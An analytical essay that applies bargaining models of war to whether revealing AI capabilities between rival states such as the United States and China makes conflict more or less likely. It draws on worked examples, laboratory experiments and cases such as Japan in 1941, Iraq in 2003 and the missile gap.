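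Private information might increase disputes without increasing wars, because states can learn about each other through a dispute. For example, one mobilises troops to show that it is serious, and the other backs down. Suppose that over the same period, ill-informed pairs of states have 400 disputes, of which 2 per cent become wars, and well-informed pairs have 200, of which 5 per cent become wars. The well-informed pairs' disputes escalate more often because ignorance has caused few of them, and the quarrels that remain are harder to settle. The ill-informed pairs therefore have more disputes but fewer wars, 8 rather than 10. Ignorance would appear to raise the risk of conflict in a study of disputes and to lower it in a study of wars.

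The numbers are invented, but the possibility they illustrate matters for any policy of disclosure. A government that reveals its strength to avoid a war would gain little if disclosure prevented only some naval incidents. Disputes still matter, since a great war can begin with one. Researchers would need to know how private information affects both the number of disputes and the share that escalate, because a single count of disputes does not separate the two effects.

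### How strong is the evidence?

The studies look more consistent when arranged by what their proxies for uncertainty measure. The last column is a judgement of how directly each proxy measures information that only one side had.

| Study | Stand-in | What happened when it was high or present | Link to private information about strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reed | Equality of power | More militarised conflict | Indirect |
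| Huth and colleagues | Structure of the great-power system | Effect depends on attitudes to risk | Very indirect |
| Bas and Schub, described by Chicago Policy Review | Outsiders who might matter in a war | Less conflict | Mostly shared uncertainty |
| Bas and Schub on secret alliances | Alliances unknown to a rival | More conflict | Direct |
| Early and Gartzke | Reconnaissance satellites, which reduce uncertainty | Less conflict | Partly direct, but surprise may explain it |
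| Rider | New leaders, among other things | More arms races | Mostly about resolve |

The secret-alliance study deserves the most weight because it measures actual secrets. Together with the satellite study, it moderately supports the claim that conflict becomes more likely when rivals know less about each other's forces. Reed's result adds little, since equality of power may matter for other reasons and the standard measure of it is poor. The study of outsiders does not contradict the others if the uncertainty it measures is mostly shared. Evidence that private information causes full-scale wars, as opposed to disputes, is weak, and so is any estimate of how many wars better information would prevent.

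The review article *Information, Uncertainty, and War* (Ramsay 2017) lists uncertainty and commitment problems as the two major causes of costly conflict in the bargaining model. The case for uncertainty rests more on the logic of the models, and on cases such as the war of 1904, than on statistical tests. Gartzke's argument gives some reason not to reject the theory over weak statistical results, since even a correct theory would leave most individual wars unexplained. But weak results do not support the theory either, because a false theory would also produce them.

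### From satellites to AI

The satellite finding seems the most relevant of these to AI disclosure, because it suggests that states became more peaceful when they could see each other better. But a satellite photographs a country without its permission, and although the country can hide things under roofs or build decoys, it doesn't choose which pictures its rival receives. When a government or firm discloses the results of its own AI tests, it chooses the tests and the date. Its rival has to consider why it was shown these results and not others, which brings back the problem of the incentive to misrepresent. Independent testing of released models, such as CAISI's work on Chinese ones, is closer to satellite photography in this respect.

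If satellites worked mainly by preventing surprise, the comparison is even weaker. An army preparing to invade has to move tanks and fuel, which satellites can detect. A state could prepare a cyber attack with AI on chips that were already running, with no visible change outside the building. Knowing the rival's latest test score would provide no warning. A government might get more warning from monitoring its own networks than from any disclosure by its rival.

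Reed's argument about equality suggests that small secrets could matter a great deal if the United States and China are close in AI-enabled strength. A better training method or a few thousand extra copies of a model might then change who expects to win. The same secret would change little if one country were far ahead. Published estimates of the gap between the two countries' models differ too much to show whether they are close, and nobody knows how many months' lead in models would amount to a large military advantage.

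The history of the capability ratio is a reason not to rely on a simple index to answer this question. Researchers used the ratio, which is calculated from CINC scores, for decades before Carroll and Kenkel checked how well it predicted the outcomes of disputes. They had nearly two centuries of data. No comparable data exist for an index based on chips and benchmark scores, because states have fought few wars with advanced AI. CINC itself doesn't count chips or models, and a new data centre would affect a state's score mainly through the electricity it uses.

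Satellites also mostly revealed existing forces. A photograph of 200 missile silos could correct a rival's estimate of 100 or 400, and most of those silos would still be there a year later. An AI disclosure can go out of date in months, but it may also reveal a trend. Suppose the United States convinced China that its best internal model was eight months ahead, and that the lead had been four months a year earlier. China would have a better estimate of the present gap, which should reduce the risk of miscalculation, but it would also have reason to expect the gap to keep growing. Early and Gartzke's result concerns states that could see each other's existing forces, so it may not apply to a rival that learns it is falling further behind.

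## Why can a lead that everyone sees still cause war?

Fearon's commitment problem remains even when everyone can see the lead. Powell works out how large and fast a shift in power must be to cause war when neither side has private information.

### One unit today and nine later

Suppose two states dispute something that yields 1 unit of value a year for ten years, so 1 unit is at stake today and 9 later. The winner of a war takes everything that remains, and each side loses 0.5 units by fighting. The states are equally strong today, but both know that one, the rising state, will be far stronger next year. The rising state makes the offers.

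The declining state has an even chance of winning a war today, so fighting now is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5, or 4.5, to it. By next year its chance will have fallen to 0.05, and a war over the remaining 9 units would be worth 0.05 × 9 − 0.5, or −0.05. It would then rather accept nothing than fight, so the rising state will have no reason to concede anything. So the declining state can count on only what it receives today, at most 1 unit. It attacks because this is much less than the 4.5 it expects from fighting now.

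If the declining state received today's unit and 4 of the later 9, each side would end up with 5 instead of 4.5. But next year the rising state would have to hand over those 4 units and keep only 5. Even if breaking its promise led to war, it could expect 0.95 × 9 − 0.5, or 8.05.

| What the declining state does | Received today | Received later | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks now | – | – | 4.5 on average |
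| Waits, and the rising state keeps its promise | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Waits, and the rising state breaks its promise | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A much smaller shift would also cause war. If the declining state's chance of winning a war next year is p, waiting gives it today's unit and then a share worth as much as a later war, 9p − 0.5. Attacking is better whenever p is below 4/9, or about 0.44, so a fall of about 6 percentage points is enough.

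The threshold is this low partly because the rising state makes all the offers and concedes as little as it can. Powell asks whether even the most generous deal the rising state would later honour could satisfy the declining state. In this example, the rising state would give up as much as 9p + 0.5 next year to avoid a war. With that deal, the declining state attacks only if its chance of winning falls below one third, a drop of about 17 points. Powell's general rule is that bargaining fails when the rising state's gain in power over one period, measured by what it could get by fighting, exceeds the amount peace would save, which is 1 unit here.

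The declining state has no motive to attack if war is costly enough. If its chance of winning will fall to 0.05, waiting is worth 1 to it and attacking is worth 5 minus the cost of war, so it stays at peace if war would cost it more than 4. If the rising state made the most generous offer it would later honour, a cost of about 1.8 to each side would be enough to prevent war.

### When losing means destruction

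In the argument so far, the worst that can happen to the declining state in peacetime is that it gets nothing. Patell and Guest consider a worse possibility, which they call "trampling". A foreign government might fear that the United States would use a decisive strategic advantage to end its country's existence. They think such a government could even see the risk of nuclear war as worth taking.

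Suppose war lowers the declining state's payoff by 5, so attacking is worth 0 and waiting is worth 1. Suppose the state also thinks that waiting leads to destruction with probability q, which would lower its payoff by 10. Waiting is then worth 1 − 10q, and the state attacks if q is above 10 per cent. If destruction would lower its payoff by 100, the state attacks if q is above 1 per cent.

But losing a war today might also mean destruction. Attacking would then be worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 10 − 5, or −5, and the declining state would attack only if it estimated the danger of waiting at more than 60 per cent. Fear of destruction therefore restores the motive to attack only when waiting looks more dangerous than fighting, and that is harder to believe if the leading state has nuclear weapons.

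Powell suggests that a leader might destroy a rival that already concedes everything because deterring an enemy indefinitely can cost more than fighting it. In the example, peace next year gives the rising state 9 units and war gives it 8.05. If it had to spend more than 0.95 units guarding against the declining state, it would prefer a war that ended the threat. President Eisenhower raised this possibility in 1953, before the Soviet Union had a large nuclear force. He seems to have believed that the United States could deter a Soviet attack, but feared that the cost of doing so indefinitely would drive it to war or dictatorship.

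### What must be true of AI for the model to apply?

In many historical cases, the rising state was the weaker one catching up. With AI, the rising state may be the one already ahead, if its lead is growing. The declining state has a motive to attack only if it expects AI to cause a large and rapid shift in power. The shift must also last long enough to matter, and an attack must have a reasonable chance of stopping it.

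The shift would be largest if AI gave the leader a decisive strategic advantage. Patell and Guest say the capabilities that might provide this advantage are speculative. Like Fearon, they think the leader would find it hard to escape severe retaliation. A smaller shift could still cause war in the example, but only because the losses from fighting were small compared with the value of the prize.

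The speed of the shift matters as much as its size. Suppose the declining state's chance still falls from 0.5 to 0.05, but by 5 points a year over nine years. War next year would be worth 0.45 × 9 − 0.5, or 3.55, to the declining state. If the rising state hands over 0.95 of today's unit, the declining state can count on 4.5 in total and has no reason to attack. The rising state can keep the peace by conceding 0.85 in the second year, 0.75 in the third, and so on, with nothing needed after the seventh. This works because each year's decline is small enough for the rising state to make up for with what it can concede that year.

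Patell and Guest mention that a small initial lead in AI may compound into a much larger one, which is a reason to expect a fast shift. But Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, call large and rapid economic shifts "exceedingly rare". If AI strengthened a state mainly through economic growth, a fast shift would therefore be an exception. Fearon's point that armies need time to build and learn to use new weapons also suggests a slower shift.

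Patell and Guest note that rivals may expect to catch up, but even a temporary lead gives its holder a reason to attack while it lasts. Suppose the declining state's chance of winning a war falls to 0.05 for one year and then returns to 0.5. If peace lasted through that year, the declining state could expect 3.5 from the last eight units, which together with today's unit is worth as much as attacking now. But during that year the leader can expect 8.05 from war, while the declining state can credibly promise it no more than 5.5 for staying at peace. The leader would attack, so the declining state would rather attack first. A temporary lead is reassuring only if it would end before the leader could use it in a war, as it might if armed forces took years to adopt each new system.

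Finally, the example assumes that winning a war settles the dispute for good, but a limited strike might fail to stop the shift. Suppose the declining state loses today's unit and another 0.5 units by striking. If the strike succeeds, the two sides stay equal and the declining state can count on 4 units later. A strike is therefore worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 37.5 per cent. Data centres are large and hard to move, but a developer can copy a trained model to another site, and people disagree about how much an attack would achieve.

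### Could the rising state hold back, or share?

The example takes the shift in power as given, but a state may be able to choose whether to rise. *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War* argues that if rivals can see this choice perfectly, "peace always prevails". In the example, the rising state gets 4.5 if it invests in its strength and the other side attacks. It can keep 5.5 if it doesn't invest and the two remain equal. It therefore does better not to invest, and there is no war.

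On this argument, the danger comes from investments that rivals may fail to detect. A state may be tempted to build up its power in secret and reveal it only once the work is done, and its rivals may attack on suspicion alone. The paper adds that the more effective preventive wars are, the more likely they are to hit states that are not building up their forces. Rivals could make this mistake about an AI programme, because they cannot see much of the work.

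The argument is less reassuring if a state loses a lot by holding back. American firms build AI mainly to make money, and a government that stopped them would give up much more than military power. If the investment in the example also brought civilian benefits worth more than 1 unit, and these survived a war, the rising state would invest even though it knew the other side would attack. A state that did hold back would also have to convince its rival that it had stopped.

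An AI leader might instead try to buy peace by sharing chips or models, but this would strengthen the rival, which could then demand more. Powell discusses earlier cases in which states bargained over sources of military power, such as Czechoslovakia in 1938 and the Golan Heights in 1967. He also describes an unpublished 1996 model by Fearon, in which the states never fight if each small concession changes the balance of power only slightly, and one side gives way step by step. War becomes possible when a small concession shifts power sharply, as when the territory given up includes a mountain pass.

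Powell calculates how large the jump in the balance of power must be when a state that can dictate terms has to satisfy a discontented rival. If war would destroy a tenth of everything at stake, the jump must be at least 11 percentage points. A thousand extra chips would probably not change the balance that much, but a model that let the rival break into military networks it could not enter before might. The leader might rather fight than hand over such a model.

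### What players did in the laboratory

Quek (2015) tested the theory in *Rationalist Experiments on War* by having pairs of volunteers bargain over 10 points, each worth 50 cents if the computer chose that round for payment. In the first stage, the players were equally strong, and war gave each 5 points minus a cost of 2. In the second stage, player A was stronger, and war gave A 7 points and B 3, again minus 2 each. A proposed a division in the first stage, and B could accept it or fight. In some rounds A had to keep to the proposal, and in others A could change it in the second stage.

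B could get 3 points by fighting at once but only 1 by fighting later. If A could change the proposal, the theory predicted that B would attack at once, because A would eventually offer it just 1 point. If the proposal was binding and both players knew the costs of war, the theory predicted no war.

The supplement to *Rationalist Experiments on War* gives the share of games that ended in war just before and after the rule changed.

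| What each player knew about the other's war cost | When promises stopped binding | When promises became binding |
|---|---|---|
| The exact cost | 33% to 67% | 56% to 11% |
| Only its possible range | 11% to 67% | 71% to 43% |

These percentages are consistent with groups of only seven to nine pairs, so a few games could account for much of any single change. Later rounds, in which B could attack without waiting for A's proposal, provide stronger evidence. Estimates from 151 decisions imply that B chose war about 73 per cent of the time when promises did not bind and 8 per cent when they did. The commitment problem clearly mattered, although B held back more than a quarter of the time when the theory predicted an attack.

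In Quek's experiment, private information made no significant difference to conflict when power was about to shift. This doesn't show that private information is harmless, because when promises did not bind, the theory predicted certain war even without it, so secrecy could not raise the predicted risk. The experiment also tested only hidden costs of war, not hidden strength, which Fey and Ramsay showed is harder to bargain around.

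### Japan's decision in 1941

Quek checked the laboratory result against the records of Japan's top-level conferences from July to December 1941. At the imperial conference in July, Japanese leaders treated war with the United States as a danger to prepare for, and no one presented a specific plan to attack it. On 1 August, the United States began a total oil embargo on Japan, which depended on imported oil. At the September conference, each of the first three speakers argued that Japan would grow weaker if it waited.

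The head of the planning board expected liquid fuel stocks to run out by the following June or July. Briefing papers for the conference warned that the United States would answer any concession by demanding more once it was stronger. In November the prime minister, Tojo Hideki, told his colleagues, "Two years from now we will have no petroleum for military use" (quoted in the supplement). Because the decline was so fast, Japan's leaders set a deadline for war, and the foreign minister complained that it left him hardly any room for diplomacy.

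Japan's leaders could see that they were losing power without any secret information, because the embargo was public and they knew how much oil they had. The case also fits poorly with the claim that visible choices keep the peace, since the United States caused the shift openly and could have reversed it. American leaders may have misjudged how Japan would respond, so uncertainty may still have contributed to the war. Quek chose this case because it combined a sharp shift in power with unusually full records, so it shows that fear of decline can persuade a government to attack, but not how often it does.

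### Evidence from many wars

Statistical studies have to measure what leaders expected, and later changes in power are a poor guide to that. *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* (2015) builds a model to forecast a state's future chance of winning a war, and finds that a state is more likely to be the target of a new war when that forecast rises. This supports the theory more directly than a comparison of equal and unequal states would. But the forecasts come from researchers, and leaders may have expected something else. States that are about to become stronger may also provoke their neighbours in other ways.

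Commitment problems may also explain why some wars become so destructive. In *Logics of War*, Weisiger (2013) divides the wars between states over the past two centuries by how long they lasted and how quickly deaths accumulated. He counts a war as long if it lasted more than a year.

| Type of war | Share of wars | Share of battle deaths | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, low intensity | 43% | 2% | Falklands, Kosovo |
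| Short, high intensity | 29% | 3% | Russo-Finnish, Persian Gulf |
| Long, low intensity | 18% | 9% | Vietnam, Franco-Turkish |
| Long, high intensity | 10% | 86% | World wars, Iran–Iraq |

Weisiger uses statistical tests and nine case studies to argue that commitment problems produce unusually long and deadly wars. Battles can settle a disagreement about strength, but a state that fears decline will still fear it after a few battles, and usually needs a very large victory to prevent the decline. The state it attacks may conclude that the attacker is aggressive by nature and would break any agreement, and so may refuse to negotiate. Weisiger's cases include the Pacific War, the Iran–Iraq War and Paraguay's war against Argentina and Brazil in the 1860s, in which Paraguay probably lost more than half its population.

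If Weisiger is right, the losses from a preventive war over AI could be far greater than the 0.5 units in the example, and a government that expected this would be less willing to start one. The Japanese navy's chief of staff had hoped to limit the burden of a long war by quickly seizing territory and raw materials. Weisiger's results do not show how often a shift in power leads to war, because his data do not include the shifts that passed peacefully.

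## When does revealing a growing lead invite the attack it was meant to prevent?

The example of one unit today and nine later assumed that both states knew how far power would shift. A government watching a rival's AI programme would have to guess. Suppose two states would have an even chance in a war today, but one of them, the leader, has better AI that its armed forces have not yet put to use. Next year the rival's chance of winning falls to 0.05 if the leader is fast and stays at 0.5 if the leader is slow. The leader knows whether it is fast or slow, but offers the rival the whole of today's unit in either case. The rival finds out only next year.

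If the leader is fast, waiting is worth 1 to the rival, because it will get nothing later. If the leader is slow, the rival can still threaten a war next year worth 0.5 × 9 − 0.5, or 4, so the leader has to concede 4 and waiting is worth 5 in total. Attacking now is worth 4.5 in both cases. If the rival believes the probability that the leader is fast is q, the expected value of waiting is 5 − 4q, so the rival attacks when q is above 12.5 per cent.

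### Secrecy, disclosure and something in between

The table gives the chance of war under three policies, assuming the rival has an accurate estimate and believes what the leader shows it.

| Chance that the leader is fast | War under secrecy | War under full disclosure | War under the best partial disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| 20% | 100% | 20% | 8.6% |
| 50% | 100% | 50% | 43% |

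If 10 per cent of leaders are fast, waiting is worth 4.6 to the rival, enough that it does not attack a leader that keeps its speed secret. Under full disclosure, it attacks whenever the leader turns out to be fast. If 20 per cent are fast, waiting is worth only 4.2, and the rival attacks any leader that keeps its speed secret, although four out of five are slow. In that case, disclosure protects the slow leaders from attack.

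In the earlier example, where state B was either strong or weak, the two states always settled once they both knew which it was, so disclosure could only reduce the risk of war. Here, revealing that the leader is advancing fast rules out a settlement, because nothing it can hand over today makes up for what its rival will lose. *Peaceful Uncertainty* makes the related point that when states have to estimate future shifts in power from past and present capabilities, commitment problems still cause wars, but fewer than predicted by models in which states know how power will shift.

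The rival prefers disclosure even when it makes war more likely. If there is a 10 per cent chance that the leader is fast, secrecy gives the rival 4.6 on average. Under disclosure it gets 4.5 by attacking a fast leader and 5 by waiting for a slow one, or 4.95 on average. The leader loses more than the rival gains from avoiding a bad peace, as its average payoff falls from 5.4 to 4.95. A rival's demand for openness is therefore not evidence that openness would make either side safer.

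The last column of the table shows the results of a policy of telling the rival only part of the truth. Suppose an inspector issues a reassuring report whenever the leader is slow, and 57 per cent of the time when the leader is fast. If the rival initially sees a 20 per cent chance that the leader is fast, a reassuring report lowers that estimate to 12.5 per cent, just low enough for the rival to wait. War happens only when a fast leader gets an alarming report, and the chance of that is 43 per cent of 20 per cent, or about 8.6 per cent. Economists call the design of such policies Bayesian persuasion, and Hennigs applied the idea to war in *Conflict Prevention by Bayesian Persuasion* (2021).

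The policy works only if the leader fixes the inspector's rule before it knows its own speed and cannot change it afterwards. A fast leader gets 9 if the rival waits and 4.5 if the rival attacks, so a leader that knew it was fast would always want the reassuring report. If all fast leaders got one, the rival would learn nothing from it, keep its estimate at 20 per cent, and attack. The rival would also have little reason to help, since the policy gives it 4.5 on average, no more than it gets by attacking at once, while full disclosure would give it 4.9.

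### Revealing strength and revealing growth

The threshold of 12.5 per cent depends on the costs of war. If war cost the rival 3 units instead of 0.5, it would attack only if it thought the probability of fast growth was more than a third. If war cost it more than 4 units, it would not attack whatever it believed about growth, so disclosure would be safe.

The threshold also depends on how strong the leader already is. In the table, the rival's chance stays at today's level if the leader is slow and falls to 0.05 if the leader is fast.

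| Rival's chance in a war today | Value of attacking now | Value of waiting if the leader is slow | Rival attacks if it puts more than this on fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.5 | 5 | 12.5% |
| 0.3 | 2.5 | 3.2 | 32% |
| 0.15 | 1 | 1.85 | Never |

A rival has less reason to attack if it learns that the leader would already win easily, but more reason if it learns that the leader is improving quickly. A single demonstration can show both. Suppose the rival initially thinks it has a 50 per cent chance of winning a war and that there is a 10 per cent chance the leader is improving quickly. It then watches the leader's AI system break into a well-defended network. If it revises these estimates to 30 per cent and 25 per cent, it still waits. If the second estimate rises to 40 per cent instead, it attacks. Revealing a lead is most dangerous when the lead is small but growing fast, because the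 rival can still win now but will soon be unable to.

### When intelligence is only partly reliable

Governments usually have some information about their rivals, but not all of it. *Attacking the Unknown Weapons of a Potential Bomb Builder* (Jelnov, Tauman and Zeckhauser, 2017) studies how intelligence affects the dealings between a possible bomb builder and a state that may attack it. The fast/slow example gives some idea of how much the quality of intelligence can matter. Suppose the rival's spies report that the leader is fast or slow, and are as likely to be right about a fast leader as about a slow one.

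| Chance that the report is right | War if 10% of leaders are fast | War if 20% are fast |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (a guess) | 0% | 100% |
| 60% | 42% | 100% |
| 80% | 26% | 32% |
| 90% | 18% | 26% |
| 100% | 10% | 20% |

Better intelligence can raise the risk of war only if the rival is not already suspicious. In that case, mediocre intelligence creates a higher risk of war than either ignorance or certainty. If one leader in ten is fast and reports are right 80 per cent of the time, spies correctly flag 8 leaders in a hundred as fast and wrongly flag another 18. A flagged leader has about a 31 per cent chance of being fast, which is well above the threshold for attack, so the rival attacks all 26. More than two thirds of these wars are against slow leaders, but the rival still does better on average by following the reports than by ignoring them.

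Published estimates of the gap between American and Chinese models disagree so much that they are probably closer to the middle of the table than to the bottom. A leader that expects its rival to receive noisy alarms may then prefer full disclosure to leaving the rival to rely on its spies, because disclosure would lead to war in 10 per cent of cases instead of 26.

Sorokin and Winter (2026), in *Informational Effects in Conflict Escalation*, model a confrontation in which two sides escalate and each decides how far to go before conceding. If neither concedes before some random point, disaster strikes and both get nothing. Each side can only estimate what it would gain by prevailing. They prove that a peaceful end becomes more likely when two similar sides both estimate their own gains more accurately, without expecting larger gains on average. This result seems to support openness in general.

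A confrontation ends as soon as one side gives way, so the side with less to gain largely determines how long it lasts. Better information moves the two sides' estimates of their gains apart, and the side that learns it has little to gain concedes sooner. The other side may hold out longer, but Sorokin and Winter prove that the earlier concession has the larger effect. In one example, conceding is worth 1 and the extra gain from prevailing is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 10. The chance of peace is 28.6 per cent if neither side knows its own gain and 53.3 per cent if each does.

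But this information stays private and concerns what winning is worth, not who would win. The model also assumes that the two sides' gains are independent, so a side that learns about its own gains learns nothing about its rival's. The leader's speed, by contrast, determines what peace is worth to the rival. Sorokin and Winter say that their result is not about disclosure to an opponent. Even in their setting, giving only one side better information can make peace less likely if the two sides start from unequal positions.

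Another of their results, closer to the AI case, is that each side holds out longer when both come to expect more from prevailing. In an example where the average expected gain rises from 1/2 to 2/3, the chance of peace falls from about 87 to 81 per cent. A demonstration could have this effect by convincing both governments that leadership in AI was worth more than they had thought, even if it revealed nothing about which of them was ahead.

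### When a state chooses whether to rise

A fast leader in the example cannot slow down, but Debs and Monteiro (2014) argue in *Known Unknowns* that most large and rapid shifts in power come from military investments that a government chooses to make, so a rival that can see them may deter them by threatening war. Deterrence then depends largely on how well the rival can see the investments.

In their model, a state may arm while a rival watches it. Suppose the state gains 4 units by arming, arming costs it 0.5 units, and a preventive war would cost the two sides 1 unit together. The rival detects arming with some probability and never receives a false alarm. Because the gain from arming is larger than the cost of war, the rival attacks whenever it detects arming. Its decision is difficult when it detects nothing.

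If the state never armed, the rival would have no reason to attack without evidence of arming, and the state would then be tempted to arm. The rival would always attack a state that always armed, so the money spent on arming would be wasted. Each side therefore has to be unpredictable. When the rival sees no evidence of arming, attacking and holding back are equally good for it if it thinks there is a 25 per cent chance that the state has armed, because a quarter of 4 units equals the 1 unit that war destroys. The state arms just often enough to keep the rival's estimate at 25 per cent. With these figures, the formulas in Debs and Monteiro's appendix give the following results.

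| Chance of detecting arming | How often the state arms | Chance of war | Share of wars against a state that had not armed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 25% | 88% | 75% |
| 50% | 40% | 80% | 56% |
| 80% | 63% | 69% | 20% |
| 90% | 0% | 0% | – |

Debs and Monteiro prove in general that better detection leads to fewer wars and that a smaller share of those wars are mistaken. But until detection is good enough to deter arming, improving it also makes arming more common. A rival with better intelligence is more reassured when it sees nothing, so the state can arm more often before the rival would attack on suspicion. Once the chance of detection reaches 87.5 per cent, arming in secret is no longer worthwhile, and both the arming and the wars stop.

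The fast/slow example and this model lead to different conclusions about disclosure. In the example, disclosure tells the rival about a shift that will happen anyway, while in this model the prospect of being seen prevents the shift. The less arming costs a state, the better detection has to be to deter it. An AI programme is closer to this model if a government starts it for military advantage and could stop it, like a secret project to build cyber weapons. It is closer to the fast/slow example if private firms build the AI models for profit.

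### Iraq in 2003

*What Caused the Iraq War?* (Debs and Monteiro 2013) applies the theory to the American invasion of Iraq. In this account, American leaders mainly wanted to stop Iraq from acquiring nuclear weapons, which would have protected Saddam Hussein from American force. After the easy victory of 1991, they expected a war against a non-nuclear Iraq to be a far smaller burden than deterring or removing a nuclear-armed Saddam.

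The attacks of 11 September 2001 explain the timing. They weakened the administration's trust that its intelligence agencies would detect threats in time and made it fear that Iraq might give a weapon to terrorists. Vice President Dick Cheney reportedly held that the United States had to treat a one per cent chance of such a disaster as a certainty. In the fast/slow example, this means a much lower threshold for attack.

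Saddam agreed in September 2002 to readmit UN inspectors after nearly four years, but their results were ambiguous, and Washington wanted incontrovertible evidence that Iraq had disarmed. After the invasion, Iraq turned out to have neither weapons of mass destruction nor a consistent programme to build them. It was in effect a slow leader that a suspicious rival took for a fast one, and full disclosure might have saved Iraq from invasion if Washington had believed it. Saddam had refused to acknowledge that his nuclear programme was gone. One possible reason, which the American-led Iraq Survey Group gave after the war, is that he wanted to keep Iran, Israel and people at home unsure.

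North Korea did have a nuclear programme, but the United States did not invade. Debs and Monteiro attribute the contrast to North Korea's ability to inflict heavy losses on the United States and its allies with conventional weapons. Because this ability already limited what Washington could do to North Korea, a North Korean bomb would also have changed less.

The political scientist David Lake doubts that this fully explains the invasion, which he attributes largely to bias and self-delusion. He says Washington ignored evidence that Iraq had ended its programmes, and Saddam failed to assess American resolve. In a reply on the blog Duck of Minerva, he adds that Debs and Monteiro turn a commitment problem into an information problem. They would partly agree, since they say war came because Saddam could not commit himself not to arm and Washington feared it would not notice in time. William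 Spaniel rejects their explanation altogether, arguing that imperfect information cannot account for the war and pointing out that Saddam took credible steps to reopen negotiations just before the fighting began.

Even if Debs and Monteiro are right, Iraq is one case, and they chose it knowing how it ended. It shows most clearly that admitting inspectors may not be enough to prevent an attack. A rival that has come to fear even unlikely threats will want more proof than an honest state may be able to give, and the absence of a secret AI programme is harder to prove than the absence of uranium enrichment plants.

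### When silence becomes alarming

Secrecy looks safe for a year when suspicion is at 10 per cent, but suspicion can grow. *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (Bas and Coe, 2016) models a state that works on a nuclear weapon over many years while another state has imperfect information about its progress. Unless the two reach a deal, the second state waits to attack until success seems imminent, even if it already knows about the programme.

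In the two-stage version of the model, the programme has to pass from an early stage to an advanced one before it can produce a weapon. The observer would attack if it knew that the programme was advanced, but in most years it learns nothing. Suppose the chance of moving to the advanced stage and the chance of then completing a weapon are both 10 per cent a year. The formula in Bas and Coe's appendix gives the probability that an observer should assign to the programme being advanced, if it once knew that the programme was at the early stage. This probability is 9 per cent after one year without news, 17 per cent after two, 33 per cent after five and 50 per cent after ten. The observer may eventually attack just because time has passed without news. Evidence that the programme is still at the early stage returns the estimate to zero.

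A leader whose programme is going slowly therefore has reason to keep showing that it is slow. In AI, ordinary model releases may do this without anyone planning it, as long as rivals think firms release their best work. If firms start to keep their strongest models for themselves, an unimpressive release will no longer reassure rivals.

Silence is less alarming when an advanced programme would soon become visible. If the chance of completing a weapon from the advanced stage were 40 per cent a year instead of 10, the observer's estimate would never rise above 17 per cent, because an advanced programme would probably have produced a weapon that everyone could see. A breakthrough that would quickly appear in commercial products is like the 40 per cent case, while one that a government could hold back for a surprise cyber attack is like the 10 per cent case.

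According to Bas and Coe, the historical evidence fits their model: the progress of nuclear programmes, and intelligence estimates of that progress, explain how most confrontations between a state seeking the bomb and a potential attacker developed and ended. The model also allows for mistaken wars and for weapons that take the observer by surprise. Bas and Coe warn that better monitoring may encourage states to seek nuclear weapons. One plausible reason is that an observer that trusts its intelligence can wait longer before attacking, which makes the early years of a programme safer for the state running it.

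In a later paper, Bas and Coe argue that a state and its rival are most likely to reach a deal when the state's programme is rudimentary or when the rival believes it is close to success, and less likely in between. A late deal has to give the state more than an early one, even though it is backed by the threat of immediate conflict rather than only sanctions. A state that expects a generous late offer will refuse an early one and keep working. On this argument, a state may sometimes want its rival to see that it has nearly succeeded, because it can get the best terms then, although that is also when the risk of attack is greatest.

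### Would fast, visible progress be safer?

Sarah Kreps, in the essays by Kreps and colleagues, argues that the greatest danger lies in the long period before AGI arrives, when states misjudge one another's capabilities and intentions. She would shorten that period by moving quickly and letting rivals follow the progress. Governments could update their expectations from published evaluations, the amount of computing power in use and information about new models, without seeing code or training data.

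If ignorance is the main source of risk, fast progress has one clear advantage, which is that it shortens the period of ambiguity. Suppose that each year of ambiguity carries a 3 per cent chance of war through miscalculation. The total risk is then about 46 per cent over twenty years and about 14 per cent over five. Fast progress would be safer unless the quicker shift in power added a separate risk of more than about 37 per cent. These figures are invented, but someone who shares Kreps's view of the danger could reasonably accept a good deal of extra risk for a shorter wait.

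Kreps's argument addresses the information problem but not the shift in power. In the fast/slow example, the rival learns from visible progress which kind of leader it faces, and fast progress makes it more likely to learn that the leader is fast. A rival that learns this attacks, even though it has misunderstood nothing. Kreps would be right if the leading states advanced at about the same pace, if AGI changed military power little, or if war were so damaging that even a state facing a steep decline preferred to wait. In all these cases, visibility would help because the truth would reassure the rival.

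A very fast shift might be over before a rival could organise an attack, unless visible progress warned the rival in advance. In the same collection, Miles Brundage fears that a state may feel it has to strike first if it thinks a rival is close to neutralising its nuclear deterrent. He also expects a fast race to make developers careless.

Kreps acknowledges a prisoner's dilemma, in which a state that opens up while its rival does not may put itself at a disadvantage. She expects authoritarian states, and any state counting on a temporary lead, to resist disclosure. She suggests that states could open up in small steps that each side can verify. Such steps would limit what either side risks at any one time, but they would not help a state whose next honest report would show that it was about to pull far ahead.

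Knowing a rival's position can cause harm even if nobody attacks. In *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a preliminary draft, Emery, Park and Trager (2022) model two developers that can move faster by spending less effort on safety, which raises the risk of a disaster that would hurt both. The developers compete less if they learn that they are far apart, but may cut corners on safety if they learn that they are close. In the model, public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only when a small lead almost guarantees victory, and it is often safer in less decisive races. This danger is an accident rather than an attack, so disclosure could reduce one risk while increasing the other.

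### The missile gap

During the Cold War, the United States publicly revealed a large and growing lead over the Soviet Union. After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957, Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out rockets like sausages. American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union could have hundreds of intercontinental missiles by the early 1960s, and John F. Kennedy campaigned in 1960 on closing this "missile gap". Satellite photographs then showed that the United States was ahead. In September 1961, American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union had 10 to 25 launchers for missiles that could reach the United States.

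So for several years, many Americans had believed their country was the declining state. They responded by building more missiles rather than attacking. The fast/slow example leaves out this option, since its rival can only wait or fight. A rival that expects to fall behind in AI can also spend more, steal designs or look for allies, and it will usually try these first if it has time.

On 21 October 1961, during the Berlin crisis, Deputy Secretary of Defense Roswell Gilpatric told business leaders that the United States was far ahead of the Soviet Union. He said that American forces could strike back after a Soviet surprise attack with at least as much as the Soviet Union could deliver by striking first. The administration wanted Khrushchev to know that it had seen through his bluff.

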